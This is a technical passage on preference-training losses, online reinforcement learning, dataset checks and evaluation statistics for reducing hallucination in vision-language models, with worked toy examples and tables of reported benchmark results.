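| Loss | Faithful | Red sofa | Five books | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +1.09 | +0.38 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Full ranking | +0.64 | +0.31 | −0.16 | −0.78 |
| One against many | +0.64 | −0.27 | −0.22 | −0.15 |

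The two losses that use the order correct the cat more than the loss that ignores it does. They also push the red sofa up, while the loss that ignores the order pushes it down.

Chen and colleagues regard the uneven weights as an advantage because training concentrates on "hard" negatives, which the model is more likely to choose. This interpretation needs some care because the weights depend on the implicit reward, which measures how much a response's probability has changed since the start of training. At the start, every implicit reward is zero, so each of the three negatives gets a weight of one third, regardless of how often the model makes that mistake.

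Later in training, the weight shifts to the negatives whose log probability has fallen least. A rare mistake may lose its share of the weight quickly. In the toy model from earlier, lowering a caption's logit by 1 reduces its log probability by 0.99 if the caption started at 1%, but only by 0.62 if it started at 50%. The rare caption's implicit reward therefore falls faster, so it gets a smaller share of the next correction.

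The weights also divide the correction only within one set. If wrong counts appear in 5% of the sets, the loss can't make up for their absence from the other 95%. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. A set with a cat, a kitten, a fox and a wrong number of books starts with three quarters of its correction going to the animal.

To avoid neglecting some errors, a builder can compare the positive response with each negative in a separate DPO pair and add up the losses, as C3PO does. In the example, the downward pushes are then 0.43 for the red sofa, 0.38 for the five books and 0.29 for the cat. The push on the cat is nearly twice as large as with the one-against-many loss, because stronger negatives no longer reduce its weight.

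The difference matters most when one negative still has a higher implicit reward than the positive response. If the positive response has a reward of 0 and the negatives have 2, 0 and −2, the strongest negative receives 87% of the correction under the one-against-many loss and 59% under separate pairs.

### Orders that mean something and orders that don't

Ranking responses is meaningful if the builder can justify the order for those particular responses. This is true of the earlier captions with nested errors. A severity scale can also work. In medicine, for example, missing a fracture matters more than naming the wrong shade of grey.

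But there is usually no reason to rank a wrong colour above a wrong count. Suppose the builder ranks them anyway, in the order faithful, red sofa, five books, cat. The toy model shows the effect of the first update from the same starting probabilities as before. To make the losses comparable, each step raises the faithful caption's logit by 0.75.

| | Faithful | Red sofa | Five books | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
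| Before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| All pairs | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Full ranking | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| One against many | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

All three losses reduce the total share of wrong captions by about the same amount. But with the full ranking, the red sofa caption becomes more common than before training, and with all pairs it stays almost as common as before. The model learns that a wrong colour is a fairly good answer because the builder ranked it second.

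If the order of the negatives varies at random from one photograph to the next, these effects largely cancel. The first update, averaged over all six orders, is the same as with the one-against-many loss. In later updates, the contradictory comparisons pull the implicit rewards of the negatives together, which adds noise but no preference for one error type.

A consistent bias in how responses are written or scored does more damage, because the model then learns the same false pattern from every photograph. For example, a builder might always write the colour error first, or a scoring program might consistently miss small changes of colour.

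Many datasets are partly ordered. Suppose a builder has a correct answer, an "I don't know" and three wrong answers in no particular order. The Plackett-Luce product can stop after the second step:

$$p = \frac{e^{r_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{r_j}} \times \frac{e^{r_2}}{\sum_{j=2}^{5} e^{r_j}}.$$

This loss ranks the correct answer above everything else and "I don't know" above the three wrong answers, without ranking the wrong answers among themselves. The derivation uses the same argument as Softmax-DPO, since the probabilities of all possible orderings of the wrong answers sum to one.

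Published results don't show which loss is better, because AMP, ESA-PO and MISP-DPO use different data, models and tests, and Softmax-DPO comes from a different field. The choice therefore depends mainly on what the builder knows about the order of the responses.

### The cost in forward passes

A forward pass is one run of a model over a response to compute its log probability. Each response needs one pass through the trained model and one through the reference model. Once a program has these log probabilities, it can compute any of the losses with a few additions, so six comparisons cost practically the same as one:

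| Loss | What the data must provide | Comparisons for 4 responses | Forward passes for 4 responses | For $K$ responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | a reliable order for each pair included | 6 | 8 | $2K$ |
| Full ranking | a reliable order for the whole list | 3 successive choices | 8 | $2K$ |
| One against many | one response better than all the others | 1 choice among 4 | 8 | $2K$ |

This assumes that the program processes the four responses together. If the builder stores the six comparisons as preference pairs and uses a standard DPO program, the program processes each response three times, which takes 24 forward passes. Three separate pairs with the same positive response take 12. Training also needs a backward pass through the trained model for each response, and processing several responses together takes more memory.

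Because the reference model is frozen, a builder can compute its half of the passes once and reuse the results in later epochs. Negative images take more compute than negative responses because the model must process each new image. MISP-DPO evaluates the positive response with four images and evaluates one negative response with the correct image. This takes five passes through each model, or ten in total, compared with four for plain DPO.

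### Scoring a group of sampled responses

The losses so far use responses that the builder prepared beforehand. Online reinforcement learning uses new ones, which the model writes during training. A common version is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *AdaptVision* (2025) sets out the procedure for a model that takes images and text:

1. The current model writes $G$ responses to the same input.
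2. A program or a judge model gives each response a reward $R_i$.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

4. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

The loss also limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a KL penalty keeps the model near the reference model.

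GRPO uses the sizes of the scores and doesn't need an order or a designated positive response. However, the scorer now determines which errors training can correct. Take the four samples from the RLAIF-V example and suppose that each error costs one point:

| Sample | Reward, all errors | Advantage | Reward, objects only | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no errors | 0 | +1.41 | 0 | +0.58 |
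| B: red sofa | −1 | 0 | 0 | +0.58 |
| C: five books | −1 | 0 | 0 | +0.58 |
| D: cat, red sofa | −2 | −1.41 | −1 | −1.73 |

With a complete scorer, B and C score exactly the group average, so they have no direct effect on the update. This group therefore doesn't correct the miscount of the books, which appears only in C. With a scorer that checks only objects, training encourages B and C, including their mistakes. A builder can't fix this by writing a better negative, because the responses come from the model.

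A separate problem is that a model can raise its score by saying less. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its caption score is the harmonic mean of Cover and the share of mentioned objects that are in the image, so a model can't do well on it by naming very few objects.

| Training | AMBER caption score | MSCOCO caption score | AMBER yes/no accuracy |
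|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 82.9 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 85.4 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 83.8 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 83.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 84.1 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 87.4 |

(DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO. SCAPO is Long and colleagues' own method.)

DPO produced better captions than GRPO but did much worse on yes/no questions. GRPO's captions scored low because they covered less. If its hallucination rate on AMBER was no higher than before training, its caption score of 69.9 implies a Cover of about 54% or 55%, down from 64%. In another test, a judge model counted the separate facts in detailed descriptions, and the average fell from 41.6 before training to 31.7 with GRPO and 24.3 with DAPO.

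The methods were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. DPO, mDPO and OPA-DPO used the model's own responses, which Qwen3.6-27B annotated. The reinforcement learning methods used DOPA, a dataset that labels each of 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 images.

Long and colleagues blame the loss of detail partly on giving a whole response one score. If a long caption has one invented object, GRPO can make its correct sentences less likely too. They therefore split each response into short parts and score each one separately. A part scores −1 if it mentions an object that isn't there, +1 if it correctly mentions a new one, and −0.1 if it mentions no object that the dataset covers. A part that only repeats correct objects scores 0.

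SCAPO uses these scores directly, without comparing them across the group, so it is online reinforcement learning but not strictly group scoring. Its improvement also comes mostly from mentioning more objects. On AMBER, Cover rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. On MMHal-Bench, however, the hallucination rate fell from 39.6% to 33.3%.

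SCAPO's advantage on the yes/no questions comes partly from having the model describe the image before it answers. With the same procedure, the untrained model reaches 86.9%, compared with SCAPO's 87.4%. The scores cover only objects, so a caption with a red sofa gets the same score as one with a blue sofa.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for GRPO on the same model in *Staying VIGILant*. They rewarded correct answers to POPE's questions about objects. Higher is better for all the scores below. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images.

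| Training | POPE, adversarial subset | MMHal-Bench score | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 80.5 | 34.5 | 48.2 |
| DPO | 82.8 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO | 84.1 | 37.5 | 50.1 |
| VIGIL | 86.9 | 40.2 | 49.5 |

VIGIL, their own method, adds a comparison to DPO in which the text tokens can't draw on the image tokens. They use the table to argue that VIGIL reduces hallucination better than GRPO, but it also shows GRPO slightly ahead of plain DPO. The lead on POPE is weak evidence, because GRPO was rewarded for the skill that POPE tests. (Another table in the paper lists DPO's 82.8 under the random subset, where the main results give 86.2, so the figures need some caution.)

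The two papers reach different conclusions about whether GRPO or DPO works better, and the rewards may explain much of the difference. A model can raise its score on a caption by leaving things out, but not on a yes/no question, which has a fixed answer. Even a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the image, because it can guess from patterns in language. Accuracy counts such a guess as a success, yet *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that existing studies often treat a drop in accuracy as an implicit sign of hallucination.

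Online training also takes more compute per input. SCAPO samples eight responses for each image and goes through the 5,000 images eight times, so the model writes about 320,000 responses. It generates each one token by token, whereas DPO can process all the tokens of a stored response at once. Scoring in DOPA takes little compute, because a program can look up the objects, so no judge model is needed.

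If the scorer reliably checks colours, counts and positions, online training has the advantage of following the model's current mistakes. If it recognises only objects, prepared negatives are the safer way to correct errors in colour, count and position. RLAIF-V lies between the two, since it samples and judges new responses in each round but trains on them with DPO.

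## Checking the data before training and the errors after it

Whichever loss a builder chooses, it only compares the responses in the dataset. Four checks can catch problems there before training starts:

1. Compare the errors in the negatives with the errors the model actually makes.
2. Look for negatives that are true.
3. Test whether the text alone reveals which response is the positive one.
4. Look for pairs that are too easy to teach the model anything.

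Comparing errors comes first because it may show that the builder needs new negatives, which would also have to go through the other three checks.

### Comparing the negatives with the model's own errors

The builder first has the model answer a few hundred prompts like those it will get in use, including short questions, long descriptions and misleading questions. A person or a stronger model then marks each false claim and labels its type. *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses GPT-4V to do this sentence by sentence, with six types: object, attribute, position, action, number, and a remainder that includes misread text. In the researchers' manual check, GPT-4V's detections and corrections were 93.5% accurate.

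The builder then labels a sample of the negatives in the same way. The result might look like this (invented numbers):

| Error type | Share of the model's errors | Share of the errors in the negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 40% | 75% |
| Attribute | 25% | 25% |
| Count | 20% | 0% |
| Relation | 15% | 0% |

Two of the four error types appear in the negatives, so error coverage is 50%. The two missing types make up 35% of the model's errors.

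The two columns don't have to match. A rare error can do a lot of harm, so it's better to set a minimum number of negatives per type than to copy the proportions among the model's own errors. The tally also has to be large enough to include the rare types. A type that makes up 2% of the model's errors has a 13% chance of being absent from 100 labelled errors, but only a 0.2% chance with 300.

### Negatives that are true

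Recipes that collect whatever the model writes under difficult conditions, such as HDPO's, can produce negatives with no errors. The simplest check is to read 200 random pairs next to their images. If all 200 negatives contain errors, probably fewer than 1.5% of the negatives in the whole dataset are correct. If ten are correct, the rate is probably between 3% and 9%, and a dataset of 6,000 pairs would contain roughly 300 that train the model against a correct answer.

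The reader should check the positive responses at the same time, because a stronger model may wrongly "correct" a true sentence, making the false version the preferred response and the true one the rejected response.

A program can help find suspicious pairs, but it can't replace a person reading them. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two models scored the positive response in BPO's training data higher than the negative one. One was a CLIP model, which scores how well a text matches an image. The other was LLaVA-v1.5-7B, whose score was the probability it gave each response.

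| Kind of pair | CLIP | LLaVA-v1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 58.8% | 84.8% |
| Captions | 89.5% | 50.5% |
| Questions about text in images | 98.3% | 62.8% |
| All | 77.3% | 64.2% |

LLaVA did no better than chance on captions, so its picking the negative caption is almost no evidence that the pair is wrong. CLIP is more useful for captions, and LLaVA for questions.

### Clues in the text

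A model can learn to prefer the positive responses without using the image, as Bunny did when Wang and colleagues trained it with the images removed. To find out whether a dataset allows this, the builder can train a small classifier on most of the pairs, without images, and see how often it picks the positive response in the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. All pairs that share an image should go on the same side of the split, or the classifier may recognise a positive response it has already seen.

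A classifier given only the word counts is a sensible first check. If the negatives are 20 words longer on average, and the lengths of both kinds of response have a standard deviation of 20 words, always picking the shorter response as the good one would be right about 76% of the time. *Style over Substance* (2026) reports that a length-only test was right on 56.1% of 1,625 pairs of descriptions of people's emotions, so length was a weak clue in that dataset.

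The next classifier uses only the text. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applies this idea to multimodal reward models by removing the images from their training data. The models learned text-only shortcuts that gave high accuracy on data similar to the training data but generalised poorly to other data.

If the text-only classifier does well, the remedy depends on the reason:

- *Length or phrasing.* A language model can rewrite the responses in one style. For part of the HDPO data, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword the negatives without changing any detail.
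- *Absurd content.* The builder should replace errors that a reader can spot without the image.
- *Lopsided content.* If cats appear only in negatives, the model can learn to avoid the word "cat". The dataset then needs photographs of cats, with "dog" as the error.

The pairs in S-VCO nearly rule out all three. Each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other, so a classifier that sees only the text can't do better than chance.

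### Pairs that are too easy

Some pairs pass all these checks, but the model learns little from them because it already separates the two responses easily. Qiu and colleagues argue that models trained with DPO overfit these easy pairs and learn too little from hard ones. They estimate how easy a pair is from the gaps between the positive and negative responses in CLIP score and in LLaVA's log probability, with larger gaps indicating easier pairs.

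To test whether easy pairs are less useful, they split BPO's data into four equal parts by the size of the gap and trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on each part with plain DPO. The table shows the percentage of responses with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench:

| Part of the data | Split by CLIP | Split by LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps (hardest pairs) | 41.3 | 46.7 |
| Second quarter | 43.0 | 42.3 |
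| Third quarter | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Largest gaps (easiest pairs) | 52.7 | 46.3 |

With the CLIP split, training on the hardest quarter of the data gave a lower rate than the 43.3 from DPO on all of it, and training on the easiest quarter barely improved on the untrained model's 54.7. But AMBER's hallucination rate hardly differed between the four CLIP quarters, at 37.5% to 38.9%. The LLaVA split shows no clear pattern on Object HalBench, possibly because Qiu and colleagues sum the tokens' log probabilities without dividing by length, so the LLaVA gap partly measures which response is longer.

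The hardest pairs weren't always the best for training. Qiu and colleagues suspect that more of the negatives in these pairs are actually correct, so a builder who wants to keep mostly hard pairs should look for mislabeled negatives there first.

Removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 43.3% to 39.0%, 38.3% and 42.7%, respectively. But it also lowered accuracy on SEED-Bench, a test of general visual ability, from 57.7% to between 50% and 52%.

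### Giving some pairs more weight

Instead of removing pairs, DA-DPO changes $\beta$ for each one. It converts both gaps to a scale from 0 to 1, averages them with weights that depend on how accurate CLIP and LLaVA are on the dataset, and adds 1. The result, $\hat\beta$, lies between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat\beta\,[\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)]\big).$$

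A higher $\hat\beta$ makes the loss on an easy pair level off sooner, but it doesn't reduce the pair's influence from the start. At the first update, an easy pair with $\hat\beta = 2$ gets twice as strong a push as a hard pair with $\hat\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.2$, the easy pair gets the weaker push only once the log ratios of the two responses in each pair differ by more than 4.4. At a difference of 10, its push is less than a third as strong as the hard pair's.

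On AMBER, DA-DPO's headline result is a drop in the share of captions with a hallucination from 35.7% with DPO to 28.0%. However, the DPO model used $\beta = 0.1$ and DA-DPO used 0.2. Qiu and colleagues also report DPO with other values:

| Training of LLaVA-v1.5-7B | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 51.0 | 54.7 | 66.1 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 35.7 | 58.4 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
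| DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 30.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 29.4 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 54.7 |
| DA-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 28.0 | 57.4 | 39.7 | 64.8 |

Since $\hat\beta$ averages about 1.5, DPO with $\beta = 0.3$ is the fairest comparison. It accounts for 6.3 of the 7.7 points on AMBER. Difficulty weighting helps more clearly on SEED-Bench, where DA-DPO kept most of the ability that DPO lost.

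Xu and colleagues choose images before they make any pairs. Their method, HD-DPO, adds noise to each image and has the model describe both the clean and the noisy version. An image scores high if the noise makes the description less probable under the language model and a worse match to the image, as measured by CLIP. They keep the 5,000 highest-scoring images out of 23,000 because they expect the model's descriptions of these images to be the least stable and contain the worst errors. GPT-4V then corrects the descriptions to produce the positive responses.

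HD-DPO also gives every false sentence a severity, which is the product of two numbers:

- *How blind the model is to the error.* The model is asked whether its own sentence contains a hallucination. The number is 0.5 if it says yes, 1 if it says yes only after seeing GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it still says no.
- *How many types of error the sentence contains.* One type counts as 1 and each further type adds 0.5. The number is multiplied by 1.2 if there is an object error.

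Suppose the model wrote "A brown dog lies on a red sofa with five books to its left". The sentence has two types of error, so its severity is $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ if the model recognises the problem at once and $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ if it never does. The severity $s$ of a whole response is the average over its false sentences, weighted by their length. It multiplies the negative response's part of the loss:

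$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - s\,\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

(OPA-DPO has a simpler version of this idea. Yang and colleagues have GPT-4V rate each sentence's hallucination from one to four and turn the rating into a weight.)

With $s = 2.25$, training pushes the negative response down more than twice as hard as it pushes the positive one up. This could make the positive response more likely to lose probability too, because the two responses share most of their words. The normalising term $Z$ in the derivation of DPO also cancels only when $s = 1$.

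Finally, HD-DPO strengthens the parts of the image that the corrected sentences describe. Xu and colleagues added these steps one at a time on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Training | AMBER yes/no accuracy | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 0.58 | 47.3 |
| DPO, 5,000 random images | 77.6 | 0.51 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 5,000 selected images | 78.4 | 0.49 | 5.6 |
| Severity added to the loss | 78.8 | 0.44 | 4.5 |
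| Image regions strengthened | 79.7 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

Plain DPO on random images brought most of the improvement, and choosing the images added little. A $\text{CHAIR}_s$ of 6.1 is far below the 16.6 that HDPO reached with 22,000 examples. Xu and colleagues don't report how many real objects the captions include, so some of the drop in $\text{CHAIR}_s$ may come from captions that include fewer objects.

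*CAT-PO* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) weights each token individually. A token's relevance score has three parts: how strongly it attends to the image, how concentrated that attention is, and how similar the token's vector is to the part of the image it attends to. A squashing function turns the score into a number $T$ between 0 and 1. The token's weight is $\lambda + T$ in the positive response and $\lambda + 1 - T$ in the negative one, where $\lambda$ is a base weight.

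Training therefore concentrates on words in the positive response that are closely tied to the image, and on words in the negative response that aren't. This suits invented objects, which have no counterpart in the image, better than wrong colours, because the model may attend to the sofa even as it wrongly writes "red". In one of the paper's examples, the similarity to the image is 0.673 for "laptop" and 0.160 for "the". If these were the complete scores, "the" would have a weight of $\lambda + 0.84$ in a negative response and "laptop" a weight of $\lambda + 0.41$.

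The method still worked well in tests. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the 5,733 pairs of the RLHF-V dataset. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate was 61.4% before training, 58.3% after DPO and 42.0% after Cat-PO. On AMBER, Hal fell from 36.4 to 27.3 with DPO and to 23.7 with Cat-PO. Cat-PO took 38% more time per example than DPO, and computing the weights, which is done once, took a little over two hours more. Zheng and colleagues leave out Cover as well.

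Like CHiP's word weights, none of these can make up for a missing error type.

### Errors by type, and what the model stopped saying

After training, the builder should repeat the tally on new images with the same prompts and labels. Using AMBER's yes/no questions instead takes less work. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), for example, reports precision and recall on these questions separately for existence, attributes and relations.

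Captions need two numbers for each error type, because a model can avoid wrong colours by not mentioning colours. Here is an invented result for 100 captions:

| | Colours mentioned | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| After training | 60 | 6 | 54 |

The error rate fell from 20% to 10%, but the captions also lost more than half of their correct colours.

For objects, AMBER's Cover measures this loss. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, CSR and HDPO lowered AMBER's hallucination rate by about the same amount, but CSR reduced Cover from 51.8 to 45.0 and HDPO only to 50.2. Training on 6,000 of HDPO's weak-vision examples improved both measures, raising Cover to 57.3 and lowering the hallucination rate slightly, from 35.1% to 32.0%. The same number of examples made with image noise raised Cover to 58.7 but also raised the hallucination rate to 47.5%.

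*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measures how much of a trained model's improvement comes from saying less. It tests four published versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B: RLAIF-V, CSR, HA-DPO, and CHAIR-DPO, which uses CHAIR itself to reward the model. Lee made the untrained model stop earlier by raising the score of its end-of-response token at every step, by enough to match the trained model's recall (the share of the real objects it names). If the untrained model then hallucinates as little as the trained one, training reduced hallucination no more than stopping early would.

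| Model | $\text{CHAIR}_i$ | Recall | Words per caption | Gain in $\text{CHAIR}_i$ | Gain at equal recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.4 | 80.5 | 90 | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 93 | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 78 | 10.5 | 2.4 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 84 | 2.3 | −1.5 |

Stopping early reproduced 61% to 86% of the gain for the first three models, and 58% to 74% on a second set of 500 images. HA-DPO had no measurable gain at equal recall. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V lost only 1.8 points of Cover, stopping early reproduced 20% of its gain.

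Measuring caption length would not have revealed this loss of objects. RLAIF-V wrote slightly more words than the untrained model but named a third fewer kinds of object. When Lee made the trained models write more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, because nearly all the added mentions were of objects already in the caption.

The comparison may slightly underrate the trained models. At equal recall, their captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the shortened ones, and the extra words may contain correct colours or positions, which recall doesn't measure.

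Lee also tried adding the missing objects back to the captions. His program takes objects that only the untrained model mentioned, keeps those it was most confident about, and appends sentences such as "There is also a handbag in the image." On new images, this brought the first three models' recall to within one point of the untrained model's. Their hallucination rates, counting each kind of object once per caption, stayed 5.2, 1.9 and 1.1 points below the untrained model's.

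### What a small test can resolve

Many of the differences reported in this literature come from only a few answers. For example, on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, Li and colleagues found 35 hallucinated answers (36.5%) after training with random negative images and 31 (32.3%) after training with selected ones.

If a test has $n$ independent questions and the measured rate is $p$, the 95% interval is approximately

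$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The table applies this to a rate of 35%. The sizes come from *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) and Lee's paper, except the one for Object HalBench.

| Test | Items | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, one question type | 12 | ±27 |
| MMHal-Bench | 96 | ±9.5 |
| Object HalBench | 300 | ±5.4 |
| CHAIR, usual sample | 500 | ±4.2 |
| AMBER, captions | 1,004 | ±3.0 |
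| POPE | 9,000 | ±1.0 |
| AMBER, yes/no questions | 14,216 | ±0.8 |

The last two intervals are too narrow because these tests include several questions about each image, and a model that misreads an image may get all of them wrong. Lee avoids this problem by resampling whole images 1,000 times and recomputing the scores each time.

When two models answer the same questions, the builder can ignore those that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose the better model fixed four answers and broke none. If each change were a coin toss, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so a net gain of four is weak evidence even when no answers were broken. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least six changes in the same direction. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the builder would need about 2,000 in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 36.5%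 and 32.3%.

By this standard, HD-DPO's three additions to plain DPO changed about two, five and three answers on MMHal-Bench, too few to rank the additions. Cat-PO's lead over DPO is about 16 answers, which is harder to explain by chance.

These intervals measure only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Training the same model again with a different random seed also changes the scores, and most of the papers report a single run.

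### Model judges

For open questions, the builder usually needs a language model to decide which answers contain a hallucination. MMHal-Bench's judge works without the image, so it may penalise a true detail that neither the human-written answer nor the list of objects mentions.

In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined several benchmarks with 20 versions of nine open models. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlations across models between two runs, between original and reworded prompts, and between automatic scores and human ratings.

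| Test | Two runs | Reworded prompts | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes/no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| MMHal-Bench, GPT-4o as judge | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

MMHal-Bench's scores matched human judgments least closely, although its makers had found that GPT-4's ratings of single answers closely matched people's. To test for the opposite weakness in the yes/no tests, Yan and colleagues reworded each question as its negation, so that the right answer flipped. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and it answered "yes" to only 2.1% of the negated questions. Some models may handle negation badly, but asking both versions is still a good way to find out whether preference training has taught a model to say "no" more often.

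The test labels also contain errors. Yan and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 84% of the POPE items and 90% of the AMBER yes/no items were valid.

In their own benchmark, the judge checks whether the main answer matches the correct one and then counts any other false claims, a narrower task than giving a mark from zero to six. The correlation with human ratings was 0.96. But a high correlation across nine different models, some much worse than others, doesn't guarantee that a judge can tell two versions of the same model apart.

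Random mistakes by the judge make differences between models look smaller. If the judge misses 10% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of clean answers, true hallucination rates of 36% and 32% appear as 38.8% and 35.6%, a gap of 3.2 points instead of 4. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can make the worse model look better. For instance, if GPT-4V wrote the corrections used for training, a related judge may give higher scores to answers in that style.

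A builder can limit these problems by keeping the exact version of the judge fixed, as *ReWEIGH the Evidence* does, and by hiding which model wrote which answer. A person should also check around 100 verdicts for each model to see whether the judge makes the same mistakes on both.

### An experiment that would separate variety from number

HDPO, AMP, C3PO and MISP-DPO all leave open whether varied negatives help because of their variety, because there are more of them, or because there are several for each input. Three training sets with 6,000 comparisons each would help to separate these explanations:

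| Training set | Images | Negatives per image | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recipe | 6,000 | 1 | one |
| Mixed recipes | 6,000 | 1 | three, for 2,000 images each |
| Three per image | 2,000 | 3 | three, all used on every image |

The difference between the single recipe and the mixed recipes shows the effect of variety. Comparing the mixed recipes with three per image then shows what changes when the negatives share the same inputs instead of being spread across different ones.

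Xu and colleagues came close to the first comparison. They trained LLaVA-1.5 six times, each time on 1,000 examples with one type of error:

| Error type in training | AMBER yes/no accuracy | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.3 | 0.58 | 47.3 |
| Object | 73.5 | 0.53 | 36.7 |
| Attribute | 74.0 | 0.58 | 37.7 |
| Position | 73.7 | 0.53 | 42.0 |
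| Action | 73.4 | 0.55 | 43.0 |
| Number | 73.6 | 0.54 | 40.7 |
| Other | 73.0 | 0.55 | 38.6 |

Training on each type of error lowered $\text{CHAIR}_s$, which measures only object errors. Learning to avoid one type of error may therefore reduce others, though the models may also have named fewer objects. A seventh run on 1,000 examples of mixed types would have shown whether variety helps when the number of examples stays the same. Separate scores for each type of error would have shown whether training on wrong numbers improves counting more than training on wrong colours does.

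The full experiment could use three recipes that each make a small edit to a checked caption, one changing an object, one a colour and one a count. All three have to work with the same prompt, which rules out HDPO's conflict recipe because it puts a false description before the question. No recipe should change spatial relations, so that the test can show whether corrections spread to a type of error that none of the models trained on.

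Several other details affect what the results would mean:

- *All three recipes need a run of their own.* Otherwise the mixed set might win only because the single recipe was a poor one. Beating the average of the three would show that mixing helps, and beating the best of them would show that it's worth the effort.
- *The number of images changes too.* The set with three negatives per image has a third as many images and positive responses. A fourth set could use the same 2,000 images with one negative each, from mixed recipes, and go through them three times as often. Comparing these two would show what the extra negatives add when the images stay the same.
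- *The loss should be the same everywhere.* Separate DPO pairs work for all the sets, with the same $\beta$ and the same number of updates.
- *The builder should choose settings on separate data.* Fu and colleagues tried several proportions of HDPO's three kinds of example and report the dataset that performed best. If they judged this on the same benchmarks, part of the result may be luck.

The test could include 2,000 questions for each of the four error types, one per image, with "yes" and "no" each correct for half of them. If two models differ in correctness on 10% of the questions of a type, the 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy is about ±1.4 percentage points. The models' captions of the same images would show whether any model had started to leave things out.

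There are six versions: three single-recipe sets, the mixed set, the set with three per image, and the repeated set. Running each with three random seeds makes 18 runs, which would take about 15 hours on eight A800 GPUs at HDPO's training speed.
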